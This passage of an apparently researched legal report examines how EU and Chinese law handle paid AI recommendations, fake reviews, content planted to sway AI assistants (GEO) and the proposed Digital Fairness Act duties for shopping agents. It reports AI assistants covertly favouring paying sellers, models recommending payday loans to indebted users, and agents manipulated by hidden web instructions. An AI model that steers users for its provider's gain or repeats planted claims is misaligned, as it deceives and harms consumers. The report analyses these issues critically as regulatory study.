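| (d) Agent commission | Point 11a if a higher commission improves the ranking; otherwise misleading omissions | Whether the fee affected the choice |

Paid placement is the simplest case. If the mattress's maker paid for it to appear in a web-based answer and the sentence mentioning it is unlabelled, the provider has probably broken point 11a. If a court decides that the answer is not a search result, the authority can still argue that the provider hid the message's commercial purpose. It would then have to show that the omission was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, which should not be difficult when the provider hid a payment from the brand it recommended.

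The Commission took a similar view of ordinary search engines in its 2016 UCPD guidance (since replaced). According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission did not regard paid results as illegal in themselves, but said that consumers expect "natural" results and need to be able to tell the two apart.

Hidden steering often falls outside the blacklist, because point 11a covers only payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The recitals to the 2019 reform, which explain the purpose of its rules, exclude payments for general services, such as listing fees and subscriptions, unless they are meant to secure a higher ranking. If a retailer paid OpenAI for a broad partnership covering payments, data and customer support, and ChatGPT then started to favour that retailer, OpenAI could argue that the retailer had not paid for a higher ranking. When a provider favours its own products,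 there may be no payment at all.

An authority would then have to rely on the rules against misleading actions and omissions. A promise of neutrality would help, as it would in the United States, because the authority could demand evidence for it. It could also help that the authority would not need to prove intent. A provider might train its model to increase revenue, and the model might learn to favor certain shops. If that misled consumers, the provider could not defend itself by showing that nobody had planned it.

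The maker and the GEO firm are the obvious enforcement targets for planted content. The UCPD's definition of a trader includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf, and the ban on fake reviews covers both submitting them and commissioning someone else to submit them. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission issues updated guidance* (2016) notes that someone who acts for another trader can share liability with that trader.

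The provider's legal position is less clear, because it did not commission the article and may not know that anyone paid for it. The law firm Wiggin (2022) reports that the Commission's current guidance, from 2021, applies the UCPD to platforms as well as to the traders that use them. However, a platform is liable only if it does something wrong itself. Under the general clause, an authority could argue that a provider failed to take reasonable care if it knew that fabricated pages were distorting its shopping advice and did nothing. One planted article in an answer would probably not be enough, because such pages are hard to detect.

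An authority has a more definite argument about reviews. A trader that gives access to consumer reviews has to tell people whether and how it ensures that they come from real customers. ChatGPT summarises reviews that OpenAI does not verify. If a summary counts as access, OpenAI has to tell users that it does not check the reviews, and a line on a help page might not be prominent enough. If ChatGPT told users that the reviews came from real buyers, OpenAI could also breach point 23b.

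The recitals to the reform are more helpful to an authority on agent commissions, because under them an increased commission can count as an indirect payment for a higher ranking. A shopping agent that lists three mattresses and puts the highest-paying seller's first would therefore need to disclose the arrangement. But if the agent buys a mattress without showing any options, its choice is hard to describe as a search result, and the authority would again have to prove a misleading omission. A flat commission that every seller pays might not be misleading at all if it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

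### What the Digital Services Act and the AI Act add

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with ChatGPT's designation under the DSA. Search Engine Journal reports that it must keep a public archive of its ads and offer an option that does not rely on profiling users, and that breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of revenue. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, OpenAI will also have to cover its advertising system when it assesses the risks its service poses to society, and approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study those risks.

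An ad archive helps authorities check visible ads, since they can compare what advertisers paid for with what users saw. It is unlikely to expose hidden steering, because a provider that conceals a preference for its partners will not enter it in the archive. Access to internal data is more promising, but researchers have to ask for the right data and connect their request to a risk that the DSA covers.

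Article 26 of the DSA also requires online platforms to let users recognise each ad in real time and see on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it. But the DSA defines a platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, and treats search engines as a separate category. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, which may leave its ads outside this rule, although the UCPD would still apply.

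The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban would cover an assistant that secretly steers its users only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Somebody who pays €200 too much for a mattress has probably not suffered significant harm, even if 100,000 other people have done the same. A system that steered people with serious debts towards payday loans, as several models did in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, would be more likely to fall under the ban.

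For ordinary shopping advice, then, the UCPD remains the main European tool.

### How many sellers comply

Two sweeps by national authorities give some idea of how well the rules work. One, whose results the Commission published in January 2022, covered 223 large websites with consumer reviews. For 144 of them, authorities could not confirm that the trader was doing enough to ensure the reviews were genuine. They suspected that at least 55% of the sites were breaking the UCPD, and planned to contact the companies and take action where necessary.

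This sweep took place before the reform's bans on unverified and fake reviews applied, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether they worked. An authority's inability to confirm proper checks also doesn't show that any particular review is false. Even so, three years later, *How to make online reviews more reliable* (2025), from the European consumer federation BEUC, still called for better enforcement of the existing rules.

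The second sweep examined 576 influencers in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, 97% published commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. The Commission announced these results in February 2024, and national authorities selected 358 of the influencers for further investigation.

The German Environment Agency, which took part in the sweep, summed up the findings in its *Social Media* as four out of five influencers violating the labelling rules. This is accurate for the accounts checked, and the sweep is good evidence that undisclosed advertising is common. But it does not measure the share of all paid posts that are unlabelled, because authorities chose which accounts to examine, and an influencer who labelled nine ads out of ten would count the same as one who labelled none.

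BEUC examined about 650 posts that 14 consumer organisations in 12 countries collected from Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat between March and September 2025. More than 350 promoted fast fashion, and more than 300, all from Instagram, promoted unhealthy food. According to BEUC's *Food and fast fashion influencers*, 67% of the food posts did not disclose a partnership with the brand. Some fashion influencers placed discount codes and promotional links in the comments below their posts, where readers could easily miss them.

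BEUC's *Influencer Marketing Unboxed* (2025) describes the exercise as a snapshot, not a scientific assessment. The organisations were looking for problematic posts in two industries they were already worried about, so the 67% may be well above the average for influencer marketing. Outsiders also cannot always tell whether a brand paid for a post or the influencer just likes the product.

BEUC submitted 13 of the food examples to the complaints system of the EU Pledge, under which large food companies voluntarily limit their advertising to children. All 13 complaints failed. BEUC now wants EU law to define influencer marketing, set one standard for disclosure and make influencers, agencies and brands jointly liable.

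In a survey for the Commission's review of consumer law, 45% of consumers had seen content that looked like paid promotion but had no clear label, according to the law firm Freshfields. Respondents could report only the advertising they recognised, so the survey probably missed the best-disguised examples.

### Why enforcement is weak

When a national authority or court does act, the penalty can be small and late. Within a week in March 2020, employees of the Danish nightclub group Rekom posted 13 five-star Trustpilot reviews of the payment app NightPay without disclosing that they worked for its parent company. *Fake and manipulated reviews*, published by the influencer marketing company Make Influence, reports that the two companies corrected this only in November 2021, after a journalist's inquiry.

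The Copenhagen City Court fined Rekom 150,000 kroner and NightPay 50,000 kroner in December 2025, more than five and a half years after the reviews appeared. The fines totalled about €27,000, or roughly €2,000 for each of the 13 fake reviews, which may be enough to make them unprofitable. But the case was unusually easy because the few reviewers were identifiable and all worked for the same group in the same country. It would be much harder to pursue a GEO firm in one country that plants articles for a seller in another to influence an AI assistant from a third.

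Penalties also differ from country to country. For coordinated cross-border actions, the UCPD requires a maximum fine of at least 4% of the provider's yearly turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown. A provider with a turnover of €300 million in those countries could face a fine of €12 million. In purely domestic cases, each country sets its own maximum, but its penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Some countries rely on courts and others on administrative authorities, which makes joint cases slower to organise.

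Several authorities may also claim jurisdiction over the same case. BEUC notes that influencer marketing can fall under consumer authorities, audiovisual regulators and the bodies that enforce the DSA. PPC Land reports that in Italy, AGCOM refused to give an opinion in any of the three chatbot cases because it considered the matter to be within its own jurisdiction. The AGCM went ahead anyway, but a more cautious authority might have waited for the dispute to be resolved.

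Even a successful national case may protect only people in that country. DeepSeek shows its new warnings in Italian to people who write in Italian, and its Italian terms to users with an Italian internet address. The AGCM described this as the first version of the site adapted to a particular country. A Polish or Portuguese user has as much reason to know about a chatbot's weaknesses but gets nothing from the Italian commitments. If each EU country's authority had to negotiate its own warning, a provider could face up to 27 negotiations over one defect.

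Coordinated action through the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network is supposed to prevent this. But an authority has to lead the case, and each may hope that another will spend the money, especially against a large foreign provider. DeepSeek, for example, has no office outside China, so collecting a fine from it could be difficult. If no authority takes the lead, the Commission cannot fine the company under the UCPD instead.

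## What would the Digital Fairness Act require of AI shopping agents?

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) is only a proposal. The European Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. The rules would apply 12 months after the agreed text enters into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls that short for a law that would make companies redesign websites and apps across the EU. The negotiations may take years. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of statements by four researchers, cites a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

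The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the UCPD but carry over its general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its blacklist into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the blacklist would have 62 entries, ten of them about manipulative design. A new chapter on "digital fairness" would add more specific duties, and any breach of them would automatically be an unfair practice. Articles 26 and 27 cover software that makes contracts for consumers.

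### Which software counts

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the law firm William Fry gives the example of software that reorders household supplies unprompted. The definition is separate from the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so it may also cover simple tools that follow fixed rules. Dolejš attributes this reading to another law firm, Bristows, and adds that a system is still covered if the user approves every purchase. Meta's Muse, which prepares purchases for the user's approval, would therefore probably count.

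Article 26 would bind any trader that offers consumers an AI shopping agent, including a retailer with its own shopping assistant and a company whose agent buys from many shops. Consumers would keep all their rights when using an agent, even if it acted entirely on its own.

Article 26 does not cover financial services, which is a serious omission. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, several models recommended payday lenders to users with money problems. An agent that arranged such a loan would not have to follow the article's rules on commissions.

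### How much the agent may do alone

The first time people use an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- they confirm every contract the agent proposes
- they confirm only certain contracts, using criteria they set themselves, such as a maximum price
- they confirm nothing, and the agent buys on its own.

A user who picked the second setting could let the agent buy anything under €50 without asking and require it to check before any other purchase. The provider would have to record this choice in a lasting form, such as an email, and let the user change it at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to give basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

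### When a commission overrides the setting

Under Article 26(4)(b), an agent must tell the user and wait for confirmation if somebody is paying its provider to propose the contract, or if the provider has a conflict of interest involving the seller. This applies even if the user has told the agent to buy without asking. According to Legal 500, the recitals mention sponsored suggestions as an example.

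Suppose a user chooses full autonomy and asks for a good double mattress for under €800. One agent costs €10 a month, and its provider takes nothing from sellers. It can pick a mattress for €700, pay for it and report back when the order is complete. Another agent is free to use, but its provider earns a 5% commission from some sellers. If it picks a €780 mattress from one of them, the provider would earn €39, so the agent has to disclose the commission and wait for the user's answer before buying.

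The clause seems to apply to each contract separately, so the free agent could still buy without asking the user when the seller pays nothing. The table applies the clause to other arrangements, again for a user who has chosen full autonomy.

| How the provider earns money | Mattress the agent picks | Must it stop and ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription only | Any independent seller's | No |
| Commission from some sellers | A paying seller's | Yes |
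| Commission from some sellers | A non-paying seller's | Apparently not |
| The same commission from every seller | Any seller's | Yes |
| Broad partnership with one retailer | That retailer's | Probably, as a conflict of interest |
| Subscription, but the provider also sells mattresses | Its own | Probably, as a conflict of interest |

The DFA would improve on current law for the arrangements in the last two rows, both of which can escape the UCPD's ban on undisclosed paid search results. An authority using Article 26(4)(b) would not have to show what a payment was for if it could show a conflict of interest. It also would not have to decide whether a purchase counts as a search result.

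The clause is broader than it needs to be because it covers providers that earn the same commission from every seller. These providers have no reason to prefer one seller, yet their agents would have to interrupt the user at every purchase. The extra interruptions may still be justified because they keep the rule simple. An authority would only have to establish that the provider was paid, without proving that the fee changed the agent's choice, which could require weeks of testing.

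William Fry calls the clause a duty of loyalty written as a product specification, and expects it to allow full autonomy only for agents without conflicts of interest. That would give providers a commercial reason to charge users instead of sellers. But another part of the DFA would make subscriptions harder to sell. According to Busch's statement in *Digitalregeln*, a free trial would become a paid contract only if the user expressly agreed at the end of it. Providers may decide that many users would rather confirm purchases themselves than pay €10 a month for an agent.

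The clause also requires less than "loyalty" suggests, because the agent does not have to find the best mattress for its user. It could comply with Article 26(4)(b) and still propose a €780 mattress when an identical one costs €700, as long as it disclosed the commission and the user agreed. The user could not tell from the price and the seller's name that a cheaper one existed.

The clause would probably not cover two kinds of covert influence, because the provider earns nothing from them. One is planted content, such as invented praise for a mattress that a GEO firm spreads across the web. A subscription agent may rely on that praise and buy the mattress without the user's confirmation. The other is the advertising that Pouryousef and colleagues found in some of the outside tools that agents use to search for products. Unless the tool's operator also provides the agent, the clause does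 not clearly require anyone to tell the user about this advertising.

### When software deals with software

Article 27 eases information duties when both sides of a transaction are automated. For example, a user's agent might send a request to a mattress shop, whose software replies with an offer. Today's rules are written for a person looking at a screen, where the shop can display its delivery costs and a clearly worded order button. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a think tank's summary of a July 2026 paper, argues that agents dealing directly with a shop's software cannot comply with many such rules. It also points out that disclosure rules reflect the limits of human attention, which agents do not share.

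This is a good reason to drop the order button, but not to stop disclosing commissions. An agent can read 40 pages of delivery terms for its user and pick out the one that matters. But it is a poor judge of whether its own provider's commission should worry the user, so the user still needs to know about the commission, even if they read nothing else.

### An assistant that only recommends

Most AI shopping advice would fall outside Article 26. An assistant that recommends a mattress and links to the shop does not make a contract or take a decision with legal effects, so it does not appear to meet the definition of an automated system. The recitals extend the definition to AI systems under human oversight, but this seems to mean systems that can make contracts while a person supervises them. L.E.K. Consulting's survey found that few people yet complete purchases entirely through an agent.

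The rules carried over from the UCPD would still apply to such an assistant, but it would remain unclear whether its answers are search results. The law could therefore clearly require disclosure of the same €39 commission if the software placed the order, but leave that duty open to dispute if the user placed it through a link.

Many assistants will both recommend products and help to buy them. ChatGPT, for example, can recommend a mattress in one conversation and, through ChatGPT Wallet, help to pay for it in another. The definition covers software that is *capable* of making contracts, which suggests that such a product is covered as a whole. But the duty to disclose a commission arises only when the agent proposes a contract. Showing a mattress with a "buy now" button looks like proposing a contract, but mentioning one in an answer about back pain probably does not. To avoid this duty,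 a provider might be tempted to make its paid recommendations in such answers and let the user ask for the mattress by name later.

Article 10 may partly close this gap. It would prohibit any trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The wording comes from the DSA, but the DSA's version binds only online platforms, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine. An authority could argue that a chat window that presents paid advice as neutral is a deceptive interface. Since a breach of Article 10 would be unfair in itself, the authority might not need to show how the payment affected anyone's decision.

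This argument is untested, and the drafters were mainly thinking of dark patterns, such as false claims that a product is about to sell out. The Commission could remove the doubt later, because Article 10 would also let it add deceptive designs to the blacklist without a new law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over that power, since only the legislature may decide the essential elements of a law. Parliament and the Council could avoid the problem by making assistants that recommend products subject to the duty to disclose payments.

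### New duties for influencers

Article 11 covers influencers, whom the proposal defines as traders who use their popularity with an audience to promote products for payment. They would have to label every such promotion clearly with the word "advertisement" or the phrase "commercial collaboration". On platforms covered by the DSA, they would also have to use the platform's own tool for declaring ads. They could not urge children to buy something or to pester their parents for it. Brands would have to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they pay follow the rules.

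This would give BEUC most of what it asked for, but not full joint liability for brands. A mattress maker could no longer argue that labelling was entirely the influencer's job, as Lord & Taylor might have argued about its Instagram posts.

Fixed wording could also help with planted content. An assistant that summarises a paid review may drop the disclosure, especially if the reviewer hid it in a phrase like "thanks to my friends at" some company. The word "advertisement" is much easier for software to find, so a provider could filter out labelled posts or repeat the label in the answer. The proposal does not seem to require either. Sellers who invent reviewers are an honest provider's biggest worry, and they will not label anything. An invented sleep expert with no following may not count as an influencer under the definition, though the carried-over bans on fake reviews and disguised advertising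 would still apply.

### Fines and the Commission's new powers

Article 30(4) of the DFA would let the Commission investigate companies and enforce the rules itself in cases of "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". The current law on cooperation between authorities defines these as infringements likely to harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the EU's population. Secret favouritism in a major assistant would easily meet this threshold.

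This power is an important reason for replacing the directive. The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly to companies, and a directive's rules do not. The Commission could not use the power if only the DFA passed, because the procedure would be set by a second proposal published the same day, a new Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, describes the fines as part of that second proposal, although the ceiling is in Article 35 of the DFA.

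The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If a provider had a turnover of €5 billion worldwide and €300 million in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €300 million, while the national maximum could be as low as €12 million.

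A single Commission case could also protect people throughout the EU, unlike Italy's case against DeepSeek. Collecting a fine from a company with no EU office would still be difficult, and national authorities would still handle small GEO firms that work in one country.

### Does Europe need new rules for agents?

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, called for rules on agents well before the Commission proposed any. According to Tamim's *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (2025), he argued that year that a DFA written for human buyers might be outdated from the start. The Commission's impact assessment cites his work, and Dolejš reports that Busch considers Articles 26 and 27 the most innovative part of the proposal. Busch thinks the duty to disclose conflicts should stop agents from becoming "double agents".

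Busch makes his fullest case in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), the paper that CERRE summarises. EU consumer law requires buyers to acknowledge expressly that an order obliges them to pay, but it does not settle whether software can do this for them. It gives little guidance on who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. It bans dark patterns aimed at people but has no equivalent protection for agents, which a web page can manipulate with hidden instructions. A retailer that runs an agent also has an incentive to make it steer customers towards the retailer's own products, perhaps without their noticing.

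Busch accepts that early rules may fit a young technology badly, but thinks delay is the greater danger. The EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had come to dominate, when intervention was difficult and costly. Some estimates put agents' share of online shopping at 10% to 20% by 2030. Nobody can know whether that is right, but the DFA might not fully apply until that year even without further delay. Waiting for better evidence could mean writing the rules around 2030 and applying them several years later.

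The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the EU regulates agents. CERRE says its research is independent, and the companies bear no responsibility for the content. Busch also asked for proportionate rules that distinguish between agents built into marketplaces, independent agents and agents built into operating systems. Article 26 distinguishes mainly by the user's setting and the provider's conflicts of interest, which is simpler and perhaps harder to evade.

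Technology trade associations had opposed any new law. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital Fairness Act* (2025), published a year before the proposal, maintained that existing law already covers misleading advertising, influencer marketing and manipulative design, and that a DFA would duplicate it. CCIA Europe (2025) likewise asked for consistent enforcement of existing rules. Three retail associations took a milder position after seeing the proposal. EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that they want lawmakers to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps, without new burdens for companies that already comply.

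The industry is largely right that influencer marketing needs better enforcement rather than new rules. Hidden advertising was already illegal when authorities found that most of the influencers they checked did not consistently disclose it, and a new label will not help much if nobody checks for it. The Commission seems to agree in part, since it wants the power to bring cases itself. The argument is weaker for AI shopping agents. Regulators could use the UCPD to punish a provider for misleading people by hiding a commission, but they could not use it to make an agent stop and ask the user whenever its provider is paid.

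European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, argued from the other side in February, nine months before the proposal. EDRi (2026) said that unfair design is a structural problem because it shapes decisions before people make a choice. It wanted the UCPD kept and amended, alongside a new regulation on structural fairness. EDRi was not discussing Article 26, but its argument applies to the article's main weakness, which is that much of the protection depends on users to choose the setting, read the disclosure and confirm the purchase. By the time the agent mentions its commission, it may have discarded 39 other mattresses, and the user can only accept or reject the one that is left.

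A stricter law could ban commissions for shopping agents, or require agents to put the user's interests first whoever pays. A ban would remove the conflict of interest but might also remove agents that are free to use, which people with little money are most likely to need. A duty to act in the user's interests would preserve free agents, but an authority would have to prove that a different mattress was better for that user. The Commission has chosen a disclosure rule, which is the easiest to check, but its value will depend on whether people read the disclosure before they confirm the purchase.

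## How does Chinese law treat paid search results, fake reviews and planted content?

The death of Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with a rare cancer, in April 2016 strongly influenced China's rules on paid recommendations. Wei had searched for treatments on Baidu, China's largest search engine, and chosen a Beijing hospital that belonged to the paramilitary police. According to CRI's *China Curbs Baidu Healthcare Ads Business after Student's Death* (2016), a state radio report, his family paid around 200,000 yuan (about $31,000 at the time) for a clinically unproven treatment, which failed. Wei wrote a post accusing the hospital and Baidu of falsely claiming a high success rate.

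Baidu sold places in its search results, and advertisers who paid more appeared higher. Medical advertising brought in 20% to 30% of its search revenue, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Baidu, China's Google, overhauls advertising following investigation*. Search made up 84% of the company's income in 2015, so medical advertisers provided roughly a fifth of the total.

The CAC investigated with the health ministry and the business regulator whose work SAMR has since taken over. The CAC found that the search results had influenced Wei's choice. Marketing-Interactive's *China orders Baidu to restrict paid search results* reports that it also found Baidu relied too heavily on paid listings and did not label them clearly, so the public were "likely to be misled". *Hospital, search engine must change after patient's death* (Hu, 2016) reports that the hospital had illegally subcontracted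 medical services to private businesses.

The investigation ended in orders, not a fine. Everson (2016) and the marketing agency Webcertain describe the main ones. Baidu had to:

- make an advertiser's credibility a major factor in ranking, instead of relying largely on price
- label paid results clearly and warn users of the risks
- limit paid results to 30% of each page
- stop promoting medical institutions that lacked official approval.

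Baidu also promised a 1 billion yuan fund for users who could show that fraudulent marketing had harmed them. Its second-quarter profit fell by 34%, according to *Baidu profit falls 34% in Q2 after ads scandal* (2016). Its chief executive, Li Yanhong, told staff that the company would move from search towards artificial intelligence, according to China Daily's *百度拟转变“商业模式”* (2016). The business newspaper Yicai warned in *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026) that planted content in AI answers could lead to another Wei Zexi case.

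The orders applied only to Baidu, but the CAC soon issued rules for every search engine. Search companies had to label all paid results, check their advertisers and limit the number of paid results on a page. They could no longer block negative information about advertisers, according to Marketing-Interactive's *China releases new search advertising rules following Baidu scandal*. A separate regulation, in force from September 2016, established that paid search results were advertisements. The CAC's rules served censorship as well as consumer protection, because they also required search engines to report banned content. Search Engine Land's *Chinese government cracks down on search ads and “banned content”* describes this requirement as tighter government control over search.

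### When a recommendation needs a label

China's Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable to consumers as advertisements. The Measures for the Administration of Internet Advertising, in force since May 2023, apply this duty to two practices that resemble AI recommendations. Anyone who sells search positions by auction must label the paid results "advertisement" and keep them distinct from unpaid results. Articles that promote a product in the form of general knowledge, personal experience or a product test must carry the same label if they include a shopping link or another way to buy.

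The condition about links could help a GEO firm, because a planted article doesn't need a link to get an AI assistant to repeat its praise. An authority could still rely on the general duty to make advertising recognisable, but it would have to show that the article was advertising, which is difficult if the payment is well hidden.

### Fake reviews and the people who organise them

The Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans false or misleading commercial claims, including claims about a product's quality, sales, user reviews or awards. It also bans helping another business make such claims by organising fake transactions. A revision in force since 15 October 2025 extends the ban on helping to include organising fake reviews.

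Chinese law on fake reviews mainly targets "brushing", in which a seller pays people to place orders, sends them an empty parcel or nothing, and refunds the price. The fake buyers then leave five-star reviews, so the seller's sales figures and rating both rise. Organisers can go to prison. In 2017 a Hangzhou court sentenced a man who had run a brushing platform to five years and nine months, partly for an earlier offence.

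Most cases end in fines, which depend on the law the regulator uses:

| Conduct | Who can be fined | Usual fine |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising that consumers cannot recognise (Advertising Law) | The publisher | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,500) |
| False advertising (Advertising Law) | The advertiser, and any agent or publisher who knew or should have known | Three to five times the advertising fee, or 200,000 to 1 million yuan if the fee is unclear or obviously too low |
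| False publicity, or organising fake sales or reviews for others (Anti-Unfair Competition Law) | The business or its helper | Up to 1 million yuan |

In serious cases of false advertising or false publicity, the maximum fine rises to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) or, for an advertisement with a known price, ten times that price. The regulator can also revoke the company's business licence.

The two laws overlap, and the choice between them affects the fine. If a GEO firm charges 50,000 yuan to spread false advertisements, the Advertising Law sets a fine of 150,000 to 250,000 yuan. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law used to set a minimum fine of 200,000 yuan for false publicity, but the 2025 revision removed it, so a regulator can now impose a much smaller fine under that law.

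SAMR publishes example cases to show local officials and companies how it interprets the law. On 6 February 2026 it released five cases about unfair competition in the AI industry. In one, the regulator fined Shanghai Qiaopin 200,000 yuan for supplying loan brokers with software that made automated sales calls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 200’000 fine against Shanghai Qiaopin*. In another, Hangzhou Boheng was fined 30,000 yuan for deceptive advertising of AI software, as Digital Policy Alert also reports.

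Neither case concerned an assistant's recommendations, but Qiaopin supplied tools, as Rytr did in the United States. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, whereas SAMR presented its case against Qiaopin as an example for others.

### The first fines for GEO firms

China had no rules specific to the GEO trade when CCTV exposed it in its 315 Gala in March 2026, according to *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026). Local regulators used existing law instead. Beijing's Chaoyang district announced a fine of 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) in June, and Shenzhen announced another for the same amount in October.

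The Beijing case began on 21 May with an inspection of Baifu Technology's offices. National Business Daily's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的* (2026) describes six plaques on the wall, one of which named the company a "3.15 integrity brand". Baifu had paid 2,400 yuan for them, and the bodies that supposedly awarded them were not legally registered.

Baifu's website also showed an invented AI search result that gave the company a score of 99.6, a market share of 49% and a renewal rate of 99%. Baifu had adapted these figures from competitors' advertising. It then paid media brokers to spread the figures, which promoted its skill at planting content, across several sites so that AI assistants would rank Baifu higher.

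The investigators also set out what Baifu did for its clients:

1. A client supplied basic information about its business.
2. Baifu used AI assistants, including ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao, to turn this into promotional articles.
3. Media brokers published the articles on sites that the assistants were likely to search.
4. Baifu aimed for the position promised in the contract, which was among the top three or top five recommendations.

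Baifu did not check whether the articles were true and could not show where their figures came from. It advertised 20 success stories but had provided these services to only 27 companies, four of them without a formal contract. In its public apology, Baifu said it had served more than a thousand clients since 2017, a figure that may include clients of its other software business. It also said the case concerned only its own publicity and had not harmed any client.

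Baifu had a point about the scope of the case, since most of the specific falsehoods the regulator listed were about Baifu itself. The officials described a business that published unchecked claims for its clients, but they reported no penalty for any of those clients.

The Shenzhen case involved the service more directly. According to IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* (2026), a small GEO firm used an analysis system to identify the kinds of content AI models tended to draw on. It then invented industry ratings and posted them on several social media platforms to make the models more likely to cite its advertising. The regulator fined the firm for false publicity.

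It is unclear whether the firm would have broken the law if its ratings had been true. The Shenzhen regulator criticised the firm for probing the models, but based the charge on its false claims. A seller who carefully used a rewriting method like CORE, which also learns from an assistant's rankings but rarely adds unsupported numbers, might avoid a similar charge.

On 8 December, Southern Metropolis Daily's *“喂AI假信息”帮客户虚假宣传* (2026) reported that a company had been fined for feeding false information to AI on behalf of clients. Regulators are therefore willing to act against the trade, but their fines are probably too small to deter it. Caixin Global reports that GEO firms charge listed companies roughly 50,000 yuan per quarter to shape the AI answers that investors see, so one client's quarterly fee would cover the Beijing or Shenzhen fine.

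### What a regulator has to prove

The clearest account of how the law applies is *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), by Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi of Nankai University's competition law centre. They argue that China has a legal basis for regulating GEO, contrary to a common complaint, and that the difficulty is classifying new conduct and dividing responsibility for it.

If a GEO firm invents a ranking, a score or an expert's test, the regulator can prove false publicity without showing that any assistant repeated the claim or that any consumer believed it. An assistant may recommend the mattress on Monday and leave it out on Tuesday, but its answers affect only the assessment of harm and the size of the fine. Planted content is therefore easier to punish than it might seem, because officials can build the case from the articles and the contract.

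The law also bans using technical means to disrupt another company's online service, but this charge needs more evidence. IT Home reports that the Beijing regulator thought Baifu's conduct had interfered with the normal operation of AI search products. Chen and Zhu are more cautious, because an assistant that cites a false article has not necessarily been disrupted in the legal sense. They would want evidence of the technical method and its effect, including tests repeated over time.

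True but one-sided material is harder to deal with. Suppose a mattress maker pays for 200 articles about the one test its mattress won and none about the five it lost. Every article is true, but together they may give an assistant a distorted picture. Chen and Zhu think this could be unlawful if it systematically misleads people, depending on the evidence in each case. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes four tests for such cases: truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. The 200 articles would fail the transparency test if they hid the maker's payment.

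Chinese courts seem not to have ruled on GEO yet. Chen and Zhu, writing in late October, look to older search engine cases for guidance, but warn that the comparison is imperfect because an assistant's answers vary. Caixin Global cites the law professor Zhao Binghao, who wants new legislation and higher penalties because the existing laws were written for traditional media.

### Standards written by the trade

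Industry bodies have moved faster than legislators. Several of them published GEO standards in 2026, and at least three of these appeared under the description of China's first:

- In June, a committee of the China General Chamber of Commerce released one for retail and distribution, which sorts violations into three grades, according to 今日热点网's *共筑AI营销合规新生态* (2026).
- In August, an association of news technology workers released one on trustworthy information, according to 中金在线's *软媒汇* (2026).
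- In October, the China Commercial Advertising Association launched a third, according to Jiemian News (2026), in *深演智能参编首份GEO团体标准*.

Pentzek (2026) explains in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* that such standards are voluntary. They cover how to measure visibility in AI answers, what to put in contracts, how to set prices and what counts as manipulation. A client could write a standard into its contract and refuse to pay a firm that broke it, but a client who wants fabricated reviews has no reason to include one.

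Some of the bodies setting rules for GEO also profit from it. Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, says it led the drafting of a GEO standard. It also launched a GEO service in May and recruited sales partners in October. Wu Shimeng (2026), in *智启生态·可信致远*, reports Xinhuanet's claim at an event that a car brand appeared among AI's top three recommendations 98% of the time. At the same event, the head of the China Advertising Association said that material from central state media carries great weight and credibility with AI.

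Xinhuanet may well check its facts more carefully than Baifu did, but a shopper who sees an assistant cite a state news site will probably assume the article is independent reporting. If a carmaker paid for it, the shopper needs to know that, even if every sentence is accurate.

### Duties on platforms and AI providers

Chinese law requires more of intermediaries than US law does. Under the 2025 revision, a platform that finds a business on its service engaging in unfair competition must take action, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. Section 230 shields US platforms that merely host a seller's false article, and the UCPD generally holds platforms liable only for their own wrongdoing.

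China's 2023 rules on generative AI require AI providers to take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable. When providers discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organisation, notes that these duties are hard to enforce when someone else has planted the misleading material on the web.

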